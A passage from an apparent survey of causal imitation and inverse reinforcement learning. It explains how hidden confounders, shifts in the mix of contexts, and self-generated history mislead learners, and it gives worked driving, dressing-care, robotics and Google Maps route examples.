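Suppose the driver kept a safe gap 60 percent of the time, and the calculation gives 80 percent for always braking and 40 percent for never braking. A learner that brakes half the time will then also keep a safe gap 60 percent of the time, although it won't brake on the same occasions as the driver. In the coin-toss example, no mixture of always braking and never braking can match the driver, because each succeeds half the time and the driver succeeds every time.

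Whether the method works therefore depends on the actual probabilities as well as the diagram. Zhang and colleagues tested it with images of handwritten digits in place of the first intermediate variable (here, the speed). The distance from the expert's rewards was 0.063, compared with 0.19 for ordinary copying.

### Adding knowledge about the reward

A learner that copies an expert's action frequencies also copies the expert's mistakes. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the criterion with the game described above so that the learner can improve on a poor expert. Their method requires some prior knowledge about the reward, such as which variables it depends on and whether it increases with a given variable.

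The learner first finds a set of inputs for each action that satisfies the sequential criterion, then removes inputs until it can't remove any more without violating it. With such a minimal set, the record determines the results of every policy that uses only those inputs, not just the policy that copies the expert. In one example with two actions, x₁ and x₂, and a recorded observation z before the second, the expected reward of a policy π is

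Σ r(x₁,x₂,z) π₁(x₁) P(z|x₁) π₂(x₂|z), with the sum running over x₁, x₂ and z.

The learner can then play the game with correct predictions for each candidate reward r. Its policy does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward if the worst-case shortfall is zero, and better if the shortfall is negative. Removing unnecessary inputs matters because a larger set may satisfy the criterion and still leave the results of other policies undetermined. In simulations that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, this method outperformed the expert, copying with inputs that satisfy the criterion matched the expert, and ordinary copying and inverse reinforcement learning did worse.

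In this game, the opponent picks the candidate reward under which the learner's policy does worst, which is not an estimate of the expert's goal. A policy that does well under all the candidates may be enough for driving, but the learner still won't know which one the expert was pursuing, or what to do in an environment where the best action differs between candidates.

### Planning for the worst environment that fits the record

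Another approach calculates limits on what an action would achieve, because the record doesn't determine the exact value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in some state an expert takes an action in a share p of cases and earns r on average when it does. A learner that always took the action would also earn r on average in those cases. The record doesn't show what the action would earn in the other cases, where the reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The action's average reward must therefore lie between pr and pr + (1 − p). In the coin-toss example, p is 0.5 and r is 1, so the limits for each action are 0.5 and 1. The true value is 0.5, the lower limit.

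In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues use such limits to prove that imitation can't be guaranteed to match the expert if a hidden variable may affect the expert's action, its reward and the next state. For a single decision, the worst case is that each action gives the learner an average reward of only pr, where p is the probability that the expert takes that action and r is the expert's average reward when it does. The expert's overall average is the sum of pr over all actions, while the learner's is a weighted average of the same numbers. The learner's is therefore smaller if the expert sometimes takes at least two actions and gets some reward from each. In 1,000 randomly generated environments of this kind, the learners consistently did worse than the expert.

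Guarantees become possible again if the hidden variable affects only the reward or only the next state. The learner optimises against the worst environment consistent with the logged data. If only the reward is uncertain, it assigns each action the lowest reward consistent with the data. If only the next state is uncertain, it uses the least favourable transition probabilities the data allow. For example, if a driver brakes 30 percent of the time and the gap then widens in 90 percent of cases, the probability that it would widen if the learner always braked is between 27 and 97 percent.

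The guarantee holds only if the calculated worst-case shortfall is zero or negative, which can be hard to achieve when the reward is uncertain. Suppose the learner can't rule out that the expert earned the same positive amount at every step, as in the coin-toss example. If the expert's actions vary in every state, the shortfall is then always positive, since any action might earn less when the learner takes it. The learner has to know enough about the reward to exclude such cases.

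A cautious approach can still work better than ignoring the missing signal. In a driving simulation where the expert knew whether the road was slippery, Ruan and colleagues' method achieved a higher average reward over 100 test drives than ordinary copying or a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. It also did best in a medical simulation based on intensive care data. These results show a benefit in particular environments, but they do not show that the learner had a guarantee there.

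### Earlier behaviour as an instrument

Some hidden influences are unknown to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates context that the expert acts on from noise that disturbs both the situation and the recorded action. It removes the effect of the noise with an instrument, which is a recorded variable that is independent of the noise, helps predict the recent situation, and affects the expert's action only through that situation.

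Suppose a driver fully corrects any sideways drift, so that a drift of 10 centimetres to the right leads to an equal correction to the left. A gust of wind pushes the car to the right and also turns the steering wheel to the right, so the recorded steering understates the driver's intended correction. If gusts account for half the variance in the car's position, and turn the wheel as much as they move the car, a learner that compares steering with position will infer a correction half as strong as the real one.

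The car's position before the gust can serve as an instrument because it affects the current position but is independent of the gust. For every centimetre of earlier drift, the current position is one centimetre further over on average and the steering correction is one centimetre larger. The ratio of the change in correction to the change in current position gives the driver's true rule.

Shao and colleagues apply this idea to whole histories. They assume that noise adds to the action and that noise k steps apart is independent. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument, and the learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

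E[action now − π(full history) | history up to k steps ago] = 0.

The DML-IL algorithm first learns to generate the last k steps from the earlier history. It then fits a policy to these generated histories, which don't share the noise in the recorded action.

The instrument handles the noise but not context that only the expert knows, which the learner has to infer from the history. Shao and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall over T steps is at most T²(cεν + 2δ). Here c measures how much the noise affects behaviour, ε is the fitting error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and δ measures how poorly the history predicts the hidden context. In the coin-toss example, earlier brake lights don't help predict the next one, so no instrument could raise the learner's average above 0.5.

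One test of DML-IL used a simulated airline whose experts knew the seasonal demand when they set ticket prices. Unpredictable operating costs also affected the prices. The data contained 40 episodes of 500 steps each. DML-IL came closest to the expert, and two methods that ignored the noise did little better than random pricing. As k, the number of steps between the end of the history and the current decision, rose from 1 to 20, DML-IL's advantage over a method that handled only the noise almost disappeared, because the older history contained little information about current demand. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robot tasks with a hidden target speed.

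### Longer tasks

Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent small errors from accumulating. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies simulated robots that walk through mazes, including a four-legged one called an ant. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, while the learner has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The wind changes between training and testing, so a learner that relies on the compass walks into walls.

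Copying the expert with the right inputs achieved 89 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71 percent in a large one and 31 percent with a humanoid robot, whose successful runs took over 1,000 steps. An earlier method that combined the criterion with inverse reinforcement learning achieved 85, 13 and 0 percent respectively. Two new algorithms averaged about 90 percent across all the tasks, while methods that ignored the causal structure had almost no success.

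The new algorithms apply the criterion to a short window of recent steps, which is valid if influences don't last longer than the window and the environment works the same way throughout. They also let the learner practise in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner can't do, so the figures for copying are a better guide to what an offline learner could achieve. The researchers designed these tasks to contain misleading inputs, so the near-zero scores of the other methods show how badly they can fail but don't measure how often they would.

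### Who supplies the diagram

The main objection to these methods is that they require knowing the causal diagram. If the tail light affected the reward only through things the drone records, such as the speed of the car in front, the diagram would have no arrow from the light to the reward, and copying the driver would work. But the drone records neither the light nor the reward, so no amount of footage can show whether the diagram should include that arrow.

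Ruan and colleagues cite the lack of reliable diagrams as a reason for using worst-case limits, which require less detail. Their method still requires knowing whether the hidden variable affects the reward, the next state or both, and a guarantee is possible in only some of these cases. Shao and colleagues' method requires a value for k that the data generally can't confirm, though statistical tests can reveal some bad choices. They advise against assuming that the method suits healthcare, where hidden influences often don't simply add to the action.

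More detailed causal knowledge can make imitation possible in cases that fail the basic criterion. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider a driver who follows speed limits that the record omits. The learner would copy the driver's average speed, which may be dangerous on a winding road. But in heavy traffic the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so copying it works. Jamshidi and colleagues show that imitation in general requires the causal diagram for each such context to meet the criterion, and that under a further condition this is also sufficient. Without that condition, deciding whether imitation is possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large diagram.

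The objection seems less serious for driving than for medicine. Engineers know which sensors a car lacks and can list most of the signals drivers use. A similar list for intensive care would have to include whatever an experienced doctor notices at the bedside and how it affects the patient.

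## Simulated dressing care when the mix of contexts changes

In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study a task in which the context is missing from the record but visible to the learner when it acts. This is easier than learning to copy drivers without ever seeing the brake lights they react to, either in the record or on the road. In one of their examples, a simulated robot learns to dress disabled patients from recordings of an expert who knew each patient's build, impairment and preferences. The recordings omit these facts, but the robot can see them when it starts work. Real records might omit them because a hospital removed personal details for privacy, or because staff only later began to write them down.

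Each episode involves one patient, so the context is the patient's hidden type. The learner can practise with patients but receives no rewards. From practice, it can learn how each type responds to each action and how common each type is. It has no information on how common each type was when the expert made the record. Context shift is the difference between the mix of contexts behind the record and the mix in later use.

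### Policies that leave the same record

In this example, every patient has one weaker arm, and the carer always starts with that arm because it is more comfortable. The reward is 1 for starting with the weaker arm and 0 otherwise. The left arm is weaker in 70 percent of patients, so the record shows that the carer starts with the left sleeve 70 percent of the time, but not why.

The learner looks for policies that would reproduce these frequencies with its own patients. Tennenholtz and colleagues call them the ambiguity set. It contains every policy π that always takes the same action in a given state and context, and for which

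Σ p(x) d(s,a | π, x) = d_record(s,a) for every s and a, with the sum running over contexts x.

Here p(x) is the share of the learner's patients who have context x. The term d(s,a | π, x) is how often following policy π would lead to state s and action a with such patients, with later steps discounted.

If the mix has not changed, only one policy fits the record. Starting with the weaker arm puts the left sleeve first 70 percent of the time, starting with the stronger arm does so 30 percent of the time, and always starting on the same side gives 0 or 100 percent. The record therefore identifies the carer's policy even though it omits what the carer acted on. But if the left arm were weaker in exactly half the patients, starting with the weaker arm and starting with the stronger arm would both fit.

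Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, when the mix is unchanged, these frequencies cannot rule out any member of the set. For each member, a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else makes it the only optimal policy. They suggest that the learner hedge by picking a member at random at the start of each episode. If a share α of the members is optimal, the average value of this strategy is at least α times the best possible value plus (1 − α) times the value of the worst member. If the left arm is weaker in half the patients and the right arm in the other half, picking at random is correct for half the patients, which is no better than always starting on the left.

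The ambiguity set uses only average frequencies, but whole episodes can contain more information. Suppose the mix is even and the carer starts with the weaker side for both the shirt and the trousers. A policy that starts with the weaker side for the shirt and the stronger side for the trousers gives the same frequencies, so it belongs to the set. But in each recorded episode the carer starts with the same side both times, which rules this policy out. Whole episodes still can't rule out a policy that always starts with the stronger side, so the worst ambiguity remains.

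### Opposite goals behind one record

If the record comes from another hospital, the learner may not know what share of its patients had a weaker left arm. There are then two possible reasons why the carers started with the left sleeve 70 percent of the time. They may have started with the weaker arm in a hospital where 70 percent of patients had a weaker left arm, or with the stronger arm in a hospital where only 30 percent did. Both explanations fit the record, but they imply opposite goals. A learner that picks the wrong one starts with the wrong arm for every patient, which is the worst possible policy whatever the later mix of patients.

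A learner that assumes the mix has not changed can end up with this policy. If 30 percent of its own patients have a weaker left arm, the ambiguity set contains only the policy of starting with the stronger arm. That policy matches the record perfectly but is wrong every time. More practice doesn't help, because it reveals the mix among the learner's own patients, not the mix behind the record. A count of patients with weaker left arms at the first hospital would settle the question.

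Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that two such policies exist whenever the context does not affect the transitions, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and the learner knows nothing about the mix behind the record. In the example, the context does not affect the transitions if the sleeves go on equally well in either order. Otherwise, a sleeve that often stuck might reveal which arm was weaker.

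The proof requires enough contexts for each action to have its own. For example, a record might contain actions 1, 2 and 3 in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. One expert could have taken them in contexts 1, 2 and 3 respectively, with the contexts occurring in those same shares. Another could have taken actions 2, 3 and 1 in those contexts, with the contexts occurring 30, 20 and 50 percent of the time. Their records would be identical, but a reward function that makes one expert perfect would give the other zero reward.

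The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, but the two explanations need not both be believable. Anyone who knows that carers try to make patients comfortable can dismiss the idea that they start with the stronger arm. But doing so assumes something about the carers' goal, which the learner was supposed to infer from the record.

### Rewards that do not depend on the context

Imitation is much easier if the context affects the transitions but not the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a finished sleeve, whoever the patient is, although different patients need different handling. The average reward is then

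Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), with the sum running over all states and actions,

so it depends only on the frequencies. Any policy that reproduces the frequencies in the record earns the same average reward as the expert did, even if the learner knows neither the reward nor the mix behind the record. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that every member of the ambiguity set is optimal, provided that the record covers every context the learner will meet.

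The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because matching the expert's past average is optimal only if no policy could do better with the new patients. Suppose half the recorded patients have arms too stiff to dress, and the expert leaves them alone and dresses the rest. Among the learner's patients, only 10 percent are too stiff, 50 percent have a tremor and 40 percent have neither problem. A policy that dresses only the patients with a tremor finishes half the sleeves, as in the record, so it belongs to the set even though the learner could have dressed 90 percent. If more than half of the new patients were too stiff, no policy could match the record and the set would be empty. The theorem does hold if the best achievable average reward is the same under both mixes.

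The researchers tested the result on a 15 by 15 grid divided by walls, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting a mine. The record did not include the layout of the walls. Changing the mix of layouts without changing the goals and mines made little difference to the agent's performance. The goal was probably about equally easy to reach under both mixes, in which case the extra condition roughly held.

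### Limits on the shift

Many tasks lie between these extremes, because the context affects both the reward and the transitions. A learner may be able to infer the context from its effect on later events, although *Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) finds that learners that practise can do this in a way that isn't possible for learners relying on recorded behaviour.

If the reward depends slightly on the context, the guarantee weakens gradually. The proof by Tennenholtz and colleagues shows that if, for every state and action, the reward in each context is within ε of some common value, every policy in the ambiguity set earns at least the expert's average in the record minus 2ε.

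They also consider limits on how much the mix of contexts can shift, measured by the odds of each context (its probability divided by the probability of all the others). If no context's odds differ between the two mixes by more than a factor of Γ, the expert's policy will reproduce the recorded frequencies to within Γ − 1, so the learner can restrict its search to policies that come this close. Suppose Γ = 1.1, which gives a margin of 0.1, and 70 percent of the learner's patients have a weaker left arm. This excludes starting with the stronger arm, which would put the left sleeve on first for 30 percent of patients instead of 70. But two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless once Γ exceeds 2.

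In the dressing example, a learner can do better by working out how large a shift each explanation requires. If 60 percent of its patients have a weaker left arm, the odds are 1.5. If the recorded carers started with the weaker arm, the odds in their hospital were 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which differs from 1.5 by a factor of 1.6. If they started with the stronger arm, the odds were 0.43, which differs by a factor of 3.5. Knowing that the odds differ by at most a factor of 3 would therefore be enough to choose the right explanation. That limit has to come from knowledge of the two hospitals, since the record doesn't contain it.

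### Failures that do not show in the fit

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested imitation without rewards in RecSim, a simulator of people using a recommendation service. The system offers slates of ten documents to users who differ in 20 features, such as their interests. The expert had access to these features, but the 100 recorded episodes omitted them. Across the recorded users, the average feature value rose from about 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. In the most extreme test, the researchers reversed this order for the users the learner interacted with.

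Without a shift, the learner scored optimally. Its score fell as the shift grew, and when the order was reversed it learned a catastrophic policy. It still seemed to have succeeded when judged by how well it matched the record, like the robot that starts with the wrong arm. The researchers say their user populations are not necessarily realistic, so the test shows how severe the failure can be but not how likely it is.

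A learner that can't see the context even when it acts may also seem to do well until the mix of contexts changes. In the maze experiments by Tagor and colleagues, learners that used the misleading compass scored about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better, until the wind changed.

The same paper includes a small example with exact figures. An agent can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds 75 percent of the time. In the record, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes succeed equally often, and the expert takes whichever it is facing. As in the maze, the learner has only a compass, which the wind deflects.

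| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Learner that follows the compass | 69% | 40% |
| Always take the sheltered route | 75% | 75% |

With the original wind, following the compass lowers performance by only six percentage points, which a noisy evaluation could easily miss. Tagor and colleagues also prove that a common remedy for shift, giving some recorded situations more weight than others, can't fix this learner. Reweighting changes how much each compass reading counts, but not the best prediction of the expert's choice for that reading.

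### Correcting the mix with true rewards

A learner that receives true rewards while it practises can try starting with the stronger arm and find out that this is wrong. It no longer needs the record to determine the goal, although the record may still help it learn faster. But a shift in the mix of contexts can make the record misleading. If the left arm is weaker in half of the learner's patients, but the left sleeve goes on first in 70 percent of the record, a learner that matches the record must start with the wrong arm for at least 20 percent of patients.

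Tennenholtz and colleagues address this with corrective trajectory sampling. Each recorded episode comes from one context, so giving whole episodes different weights can imitate a different mix. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and observe how often each state and action occurs.
2. Try many ways of weighting the recorded episodes, and keep the one that comes closest to these frequencies.
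3. Add a bonus to the true reward for behaving like the reweighted record.
4. Improve the policy using the combined reward.

In the example, the learner can reduce the weight of the left-sleeve episodes until they make up half the record. Starting with the weaker arm and starting with the stronger arm then both match the record perfectly, but the first earns the full reward and the second earns nothing, so the true reward determines the choice between them.

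The researchers prove that an idealised version of the method converges to an optimal policy under any shift, if the record covers every context met later. They do not prove that the record makes learning faster, which is the only reason to use it once rewards are available.

They looked for such a benefit in simulations of robots that feed, dress and bathe patients and give them drinks. To create a shift, they drew some of the recorded patients from altered populations, 30 percent in the small-shift tests and 80 percent in the large-shift tests. In one altered population, 80 percent of patients were men instead of 30 percent, and 70 percent had a tremor instead of 20 percent. The expert had trained with a detailed reward that included the distance to the goal, while the learner's reward left it out.

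The shift strongly affected performance in feeding, drinking and dressing. In a dressing test, a robot that didn't correct for the shift failed to learn to perform well, and the correction could improve results considerably. Still, in all four tasks, learners that used the record did better than the same algorithm without it, whether or not they corrected for the shift. The results are averages of only five runs, but they suggest that a record with the wrong mix of contexts can still be useful to a learner that has true rewards.

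### What an offline learner would need

These positive results all assume that the learner can interact with the environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do. To work out the ambiguity set, the learner must know how each kind of patient responds to each action and how common each kind is now. An offline learner might get this information from medical research and a hospital's current patient list, but it cannot use corrective trajectory sampling, which requires the learner to run its own policies and receive rewards for them.

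Adding rewards to the record would not fully solve the problem. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, consider single decisions where each action's reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which the record omits. With two features, the reward might be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with only x₁ in the record. Fitting the recorded rewards to x₁ gives the number

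w₁ + c·w₂,

where c measures how closely x₂ follows x₁ in the cases where the agent took that action. If the learner knew c, this would reduce two unknown weights to one. But c depends on the missing feature, so the learner has to estimate it by interacting with the environment, for example by observing what the original agent does when both features are visible.

An offline learner can do more if the record contains noisy measurements of the context. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider records where, for example, vital signs imperfectly indicate how ill a patient is. A learner that copies the expert's response to each measurement may fail at a hospital whose devices are calibrated differently. Bo and Ghassami instead look for the action that the expert would choose most often in each recorded state if the hidden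 context varied as it does in the whole population. They give conditions under which the record determines this policy, including that the measurement depends on the recorded state only through the hidden context. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, their method withstood shifts better than copying did.

This policy depends on how common each context is, but not on how the hospital measures the context. In the dressing example, it would start with the left sleeve for everyone, which is wrong for 70 percent of patients at a hospital with the opposite mix.

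## Simulated robots that must infer the context from history

The dressing robot could see each patient's context when it started work. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that can't see the context but may be able to work it out during an episode. In one task, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah must run at a target speed that differs between episodes. The expert knows the target. The learner sees only whether the robot is running above or below the target speed, but can narrow it down by speeding up and slowing down.

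### Two conditions for catching up with the expert

A learner that must infer the context from history will make mistakes at first, so Swamy and colleagues compare its average reward per step with the expert's over a very long episode. They prove that a learner that practises in the environment can match the expert's average under two conditions.

The first condition is that the history eventually reveals the context. As the episode gets longer, some function of past states and actions must come arbitrarily close to the true reward, which depends on the context. The above-or-below signal makes this possible for HalfCheetah. Without it, the robot could run forever and produce no evidence about the target. The condition therefore excludes hidden preferences that affect only the expert's choices.

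The second condition is that early mistakes can be undone. Swamy and colleagues define a constant H as the most total reward the expert could lose by taking one wrong action and then carrying on as usual. H is small if the expert can only make mistakes like running too fast for a moment, but it grows with the episode's length if the expert can fall off a cliff and lose all future reward.

Let ε be the learner's error late in the episode. If the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, its long-run average shortfall is at most εH. If it practises until its behaviour matches the record, as in many forms of inverse reinforcement learning, the shortfall is at most ε. In both cases, 100 bad steps at the start of a 10,000-step episode hardly affect the average. For a learner trained only on the record, the upper bound is the sum of its errors over the whole episode, which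 can be large even if the late errors are tiny.

To show that this weaker guarantee can matter, Swamy and colleagues describe a learner that walks along a cliff and steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Its error shrinks towards zero, but it has only a 1 percent chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps. This example has no hidden context, and the learner cannot recover from a fall, so it is weak evidence about tasks that meet both conditions. The stronger evidence for those tasks comes from how offline learners misread their own history.

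### How a learner misreads its own actions

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize, so every opened box in the record contains it. A learner trained to predict what comes next will open a box at random and then predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

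In a longer task, the mistake can outweigh the evidence from results. Suppose the target speed is either fast or slow, with equal probability. At each step, the expert chooses the right speed 90 percent of the time. A signal then reports whether the choice was right, and this report is correct 70 percent of the time. The learner chooses its speed by predicting what the expert would do next.

The target is slow, but the learner happens to start by running fast, and the signal indicates a mistake. In the record, an expert who ran fast was nine times as likely to have a fast target as a slow one. The signal favours a slow target by only 7 to 3. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9 to 1 that the target is fast, or a probability of 79 percent. But the learner chose its action at random, so the action is not evidence about the target, and the correct probability is 30 percent. If the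 learner keeps running fast and the signal keeps indicating a mistake, the gap between the two probabilities grows.

| Reported mistakes while running fast | Probability of a fast target, counting own actions | Probability of a fast target, ignoring own actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 7% |

In general, a learner that reads its history as if the expert had produced it calculates

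P(c | history) ∝ P(c) Π P(a | s,c) P(s' | s,a,c),

where c is the context and the product runs over past steps. The correction is to leave out P(a | s,c), the probability that the expert would have taken each action. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating the learner's own actions as interventions. A learner that only wants to infer the expert's goal from the record should keep this factor, because the expert's actions do contain information about what the expert knew. The factor becomes misleading when the learner starts to act.

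### When the misreading does lasting damage

A longer episode doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In the example, once the learner is almost certain of the wrong speed, its own choices add evidence for that speed about five times as fast as the signals remove it, measured in log odds. The signals would remove it faster than the choices add it if the signal were right more often than the expert, so a more reliable expert can leave a more misleading record.

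Swamy and colleagues found a similar tipping point in simulations of a five-armed slot machine with one correct arm. They varied how often the expert chose the wrong arm and how often the feedback was false. At some settings, a learner that treated its own past actions as evidence about the correct arm matched the expert. After a small change in either rate, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 steps. A learner that ignored its own actions matched the expert at every setting except where the feedback was pure noise. Both learners used the true probabilities, so the experiment measures the effect of misreading the history rather than the benefit of practice.

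Ortega and colleagues focus mainly on large sequence models, such as language models, which predict each word from earlier text that may include their own output. They argue that such a model can treat its own false statement as evidence that the statement is true. They expect this effect to be small when people's contributions to the text are informative enough.

For HalfCheetah, Swamy and colleagues gave the learner 25 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. Copying the expert worked worse when the learner could use the last five steps than when it saw only the current state. DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done, showed no such decline. The results were similar for a four-legged robot whose target speed stayed hidden for the first 200 steps. DAgger also teaches the learner to handle situations missing from the record, so its overall advantage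 isn't all due to the hidden context. The offline learner's decline when given history is better evidence that it misreads that history.

### Inferring the context from what happens next

An offline learner can't use DAgger, because the record doesn't show what would have followed a different action. Switching to another recorded episode that contains the learner's action doesn't help, because the expert may have acted on a different context there. Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger record has the same problem.

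Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's answers with practice. Their method has four parts:

1. The learner acts in the environment without knowing the context.
2. It trains a model to infer, from the transitions in these episodes, a context that helps predict the next state. The learner's actions did not depend on the true context, so the model can't learn to use them as evidence.
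3. It uses the model to infer the context of each episode in the expert's record.
4. It fits a policy that copies the expert, given the state and the inferred context.

In use, the learner updates its estimate of the context after each step and acts on the new estimate. The method needs no rewards or further help from the expert, but it needs access to the environment and a context that stays fixed during an episode.

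Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot with a hidden destination, and a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. It matched DAgger on two of the tasks and came close on the third. Ordinary copying did much worse, even with unlimited expert episodes. A form of inverse reinforcement learning that practises in the environment should in theory have coped with the hidden context, but it beat ordinary copying only on the lander. The guarantees of Swamy and colleagues therefore seem hard to achieve in practice.

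Vuorio and colleagues prove that a learner can find the corrected policy from the record alone if it has infinitely many episodes of infinite length, and the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often in each one. Swamy and colleagues' claim that practice is necessary for preventing the failure is therefore too strong. Under these conditions, the learner can estimate the transitions and the expert's policy separately for each episode. When it acts, it gives most weight to the recorded episodes whose transitions best predict what it sees, and ignores how well their actions match its own. The assumption that the expert tries every action is demanding, because a good expert rarely tries bad ones.

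### Recovering a context that changes

The context may also change during an episode, as wind does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers changing contexts that even the expert only partly knows. In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) build on Hu and Shum's four-period result to prove that four consecutive steps, from two before the current step to one after it, can be enough to recover a changing context. The context is identifiable only up to relabelling, so the learner can distinguish two wind conditions without knowing which wind is stronger.

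Their theorem assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. It also requires certain relationships between steps to be invertible, so that different mixes of contexts lead to different distributions of the next observation. With a finite number of contexts, this is the same kind of rank condition as the one for bus types. Similar conditions apply to how earlier observations relate to later ones.

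The contexts must also differ in how strongly each observation depends on the previous one. If y and y' are two possible earlier observations and x and x' two possible current ones, the ratio

k = P(x | y,c) P(x' | y',c) / [P(x' | y,c) P(x | y',c)]

must differ between any two contexts c for some choice of observations.

A context can have a large influence on what happens without satisfying these conditions, although Feng and colleagues consider them mild, arguing that they require only that the context have some influence. Suppose a robot is either fast or slow at each step. In calm weather, it has a 50 percent chance of being fast at the next step if it is fast now, and a 20 percent chance if it is slow now. With a tailwind, the chances are 80 and 50 percent. The wind clearly matters, but k is 4 in both cases. The learner might still recover the wind in some other way, but the theorem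 doesn't guarantee it.

In tests on HalfCheetah, the conditions roughly held when the wind varied strongly. When it barely varied, the contexts were hard to distinguish, but knowing the wind then made little difference to the reward. With strongly varying wind, the full system scored −73.5, compared with −103.5 for a version that did not infer the context. The system has to predict the next step because it hasn't happened when the robot acts. Using this prediction raised the error in the inferred wind from 0.12 to 0.18. In practice, blocks of 6 to 20 steps worked better than blocks of four.

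The four steps include the expert's actions, so the theorem shows how to recover contexts from a record. It doesn't rule out that a learner will later misread its own actions.

### Recorded variables as proxies

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) aim to estimate how well a new policy would do when the record comes from an expert who knew the context. They use past and present observations as proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the missing context. Their approach doesn't need to work out the context in each episode.

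In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients are frail, which the doctors know but the record omits. Doctors treat 90 percent of frail patients and 10 percent of the others. With treatment, 30 percent of frail patients and 90 percent of the others recover, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 60 percent. In the record, only 36 percent of treated patients recover, because most of them are frail.

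The record also has two readings for each patient, one from yesterday and one from today. Each reading is high for 80 percent of frail patients and 20 percent of the others. The readings affect neither the treatment nor the recovery.

| Treated patients | High reading today | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| High reading yesterday | 78% | 32% |
| Low reading yesterday | 62% | 48% |

Between the two groups, recovery rises by one percentage point for each one-point drop in the share of high readings today. Across all patients, treated or not, 50 percent have a high reading today. Extending this linear trend to 50 percent gives a recovery rate of 60 percent, which is correct.

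The calculation works because yesterday's reading gives information about today's context. If the context were redrawn every day, the two groups would have the same share of high readings and the same recovery rate, so there would be no line to extend. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that their method fails in this case for the same reason.

With more possible values, the line becomes a matrix that the learner has to invert. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos require two invertible matrices for each action. The first gives the probability of each observation after each previous observation, and the second gives the probability of each full state (the observed state together with the context) after each previous observation. But the second matrix can't be invertible if the context has more than one value, because it isn't square. Their simulated hospital has four health states and two risk profiles,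 so the matrix has eight rows, one for each full state, but only four columns, one for each observation. The proxies would need at least as many values as there are full states.

The method also corrects only the rewards and still uses the recorded transitions, which reflect the kinds of patients doctors gave each treatment to. In the simulation, it earned about 1.4 percent more reward than a learner that ignored the context, which is weak support for the method.

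This correction is harder to use for inferring a goal, because it needs recorded rewards. A learner could apply the same calculation to recorded recoveries, but this would show what the treatment achieves, not how much the doctors value recovery compared with side effects or cost. The method of Vuorio and colleagues, the theorem of Feng and colleagues, and Bo and Ghassami's method for noisy measurements don't need recorded rewards. A learner that recovers the contexts can fit a separate reward to each one, as with the types of bus, though potential shaping leaves the same ambiguity.

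## Route choices in Google Maps and the use of many environments

Records from several environments can reduce the ambiguity that potential shaping leaves, and few records cover as many places as Google Maps trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used about 110 million of these trips to infer how travellers weigh journey time against other features of a route. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning.

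The trips were recorded over two weeks, as people drove or rode two-wheelers such as mopeds with directions from the app. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The model's states are the 200 million road segments, and its actions are turns. Every segment has a penalty (a reward of zero or less), and the traveller tries to reach the destination with the smallest total penalty, without discounting. The recorded features of a segment include its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

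### How the model learns from a trip

The full soft-optimal calculation allows for every possible route, which is slow on a large network. Barnes and colleagues use it only for the first few choices and assume that the traveller then takes the single best route. For each recorded trip, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Using the current rewards, find the cheapest route to the destination from every segment.
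2. Starting from these costs, apply the soft-optimal formula H times, so that the next H choices allow for all the alternatives.
3. Compare the segments that this simulated traveller uses with those in the recorded trip.
4. Adjust the rewards so that the recorded segments become more attractive and the others less so.

With H set to 10, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than with the full calculation. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering all nearby options and only approximating the rest.

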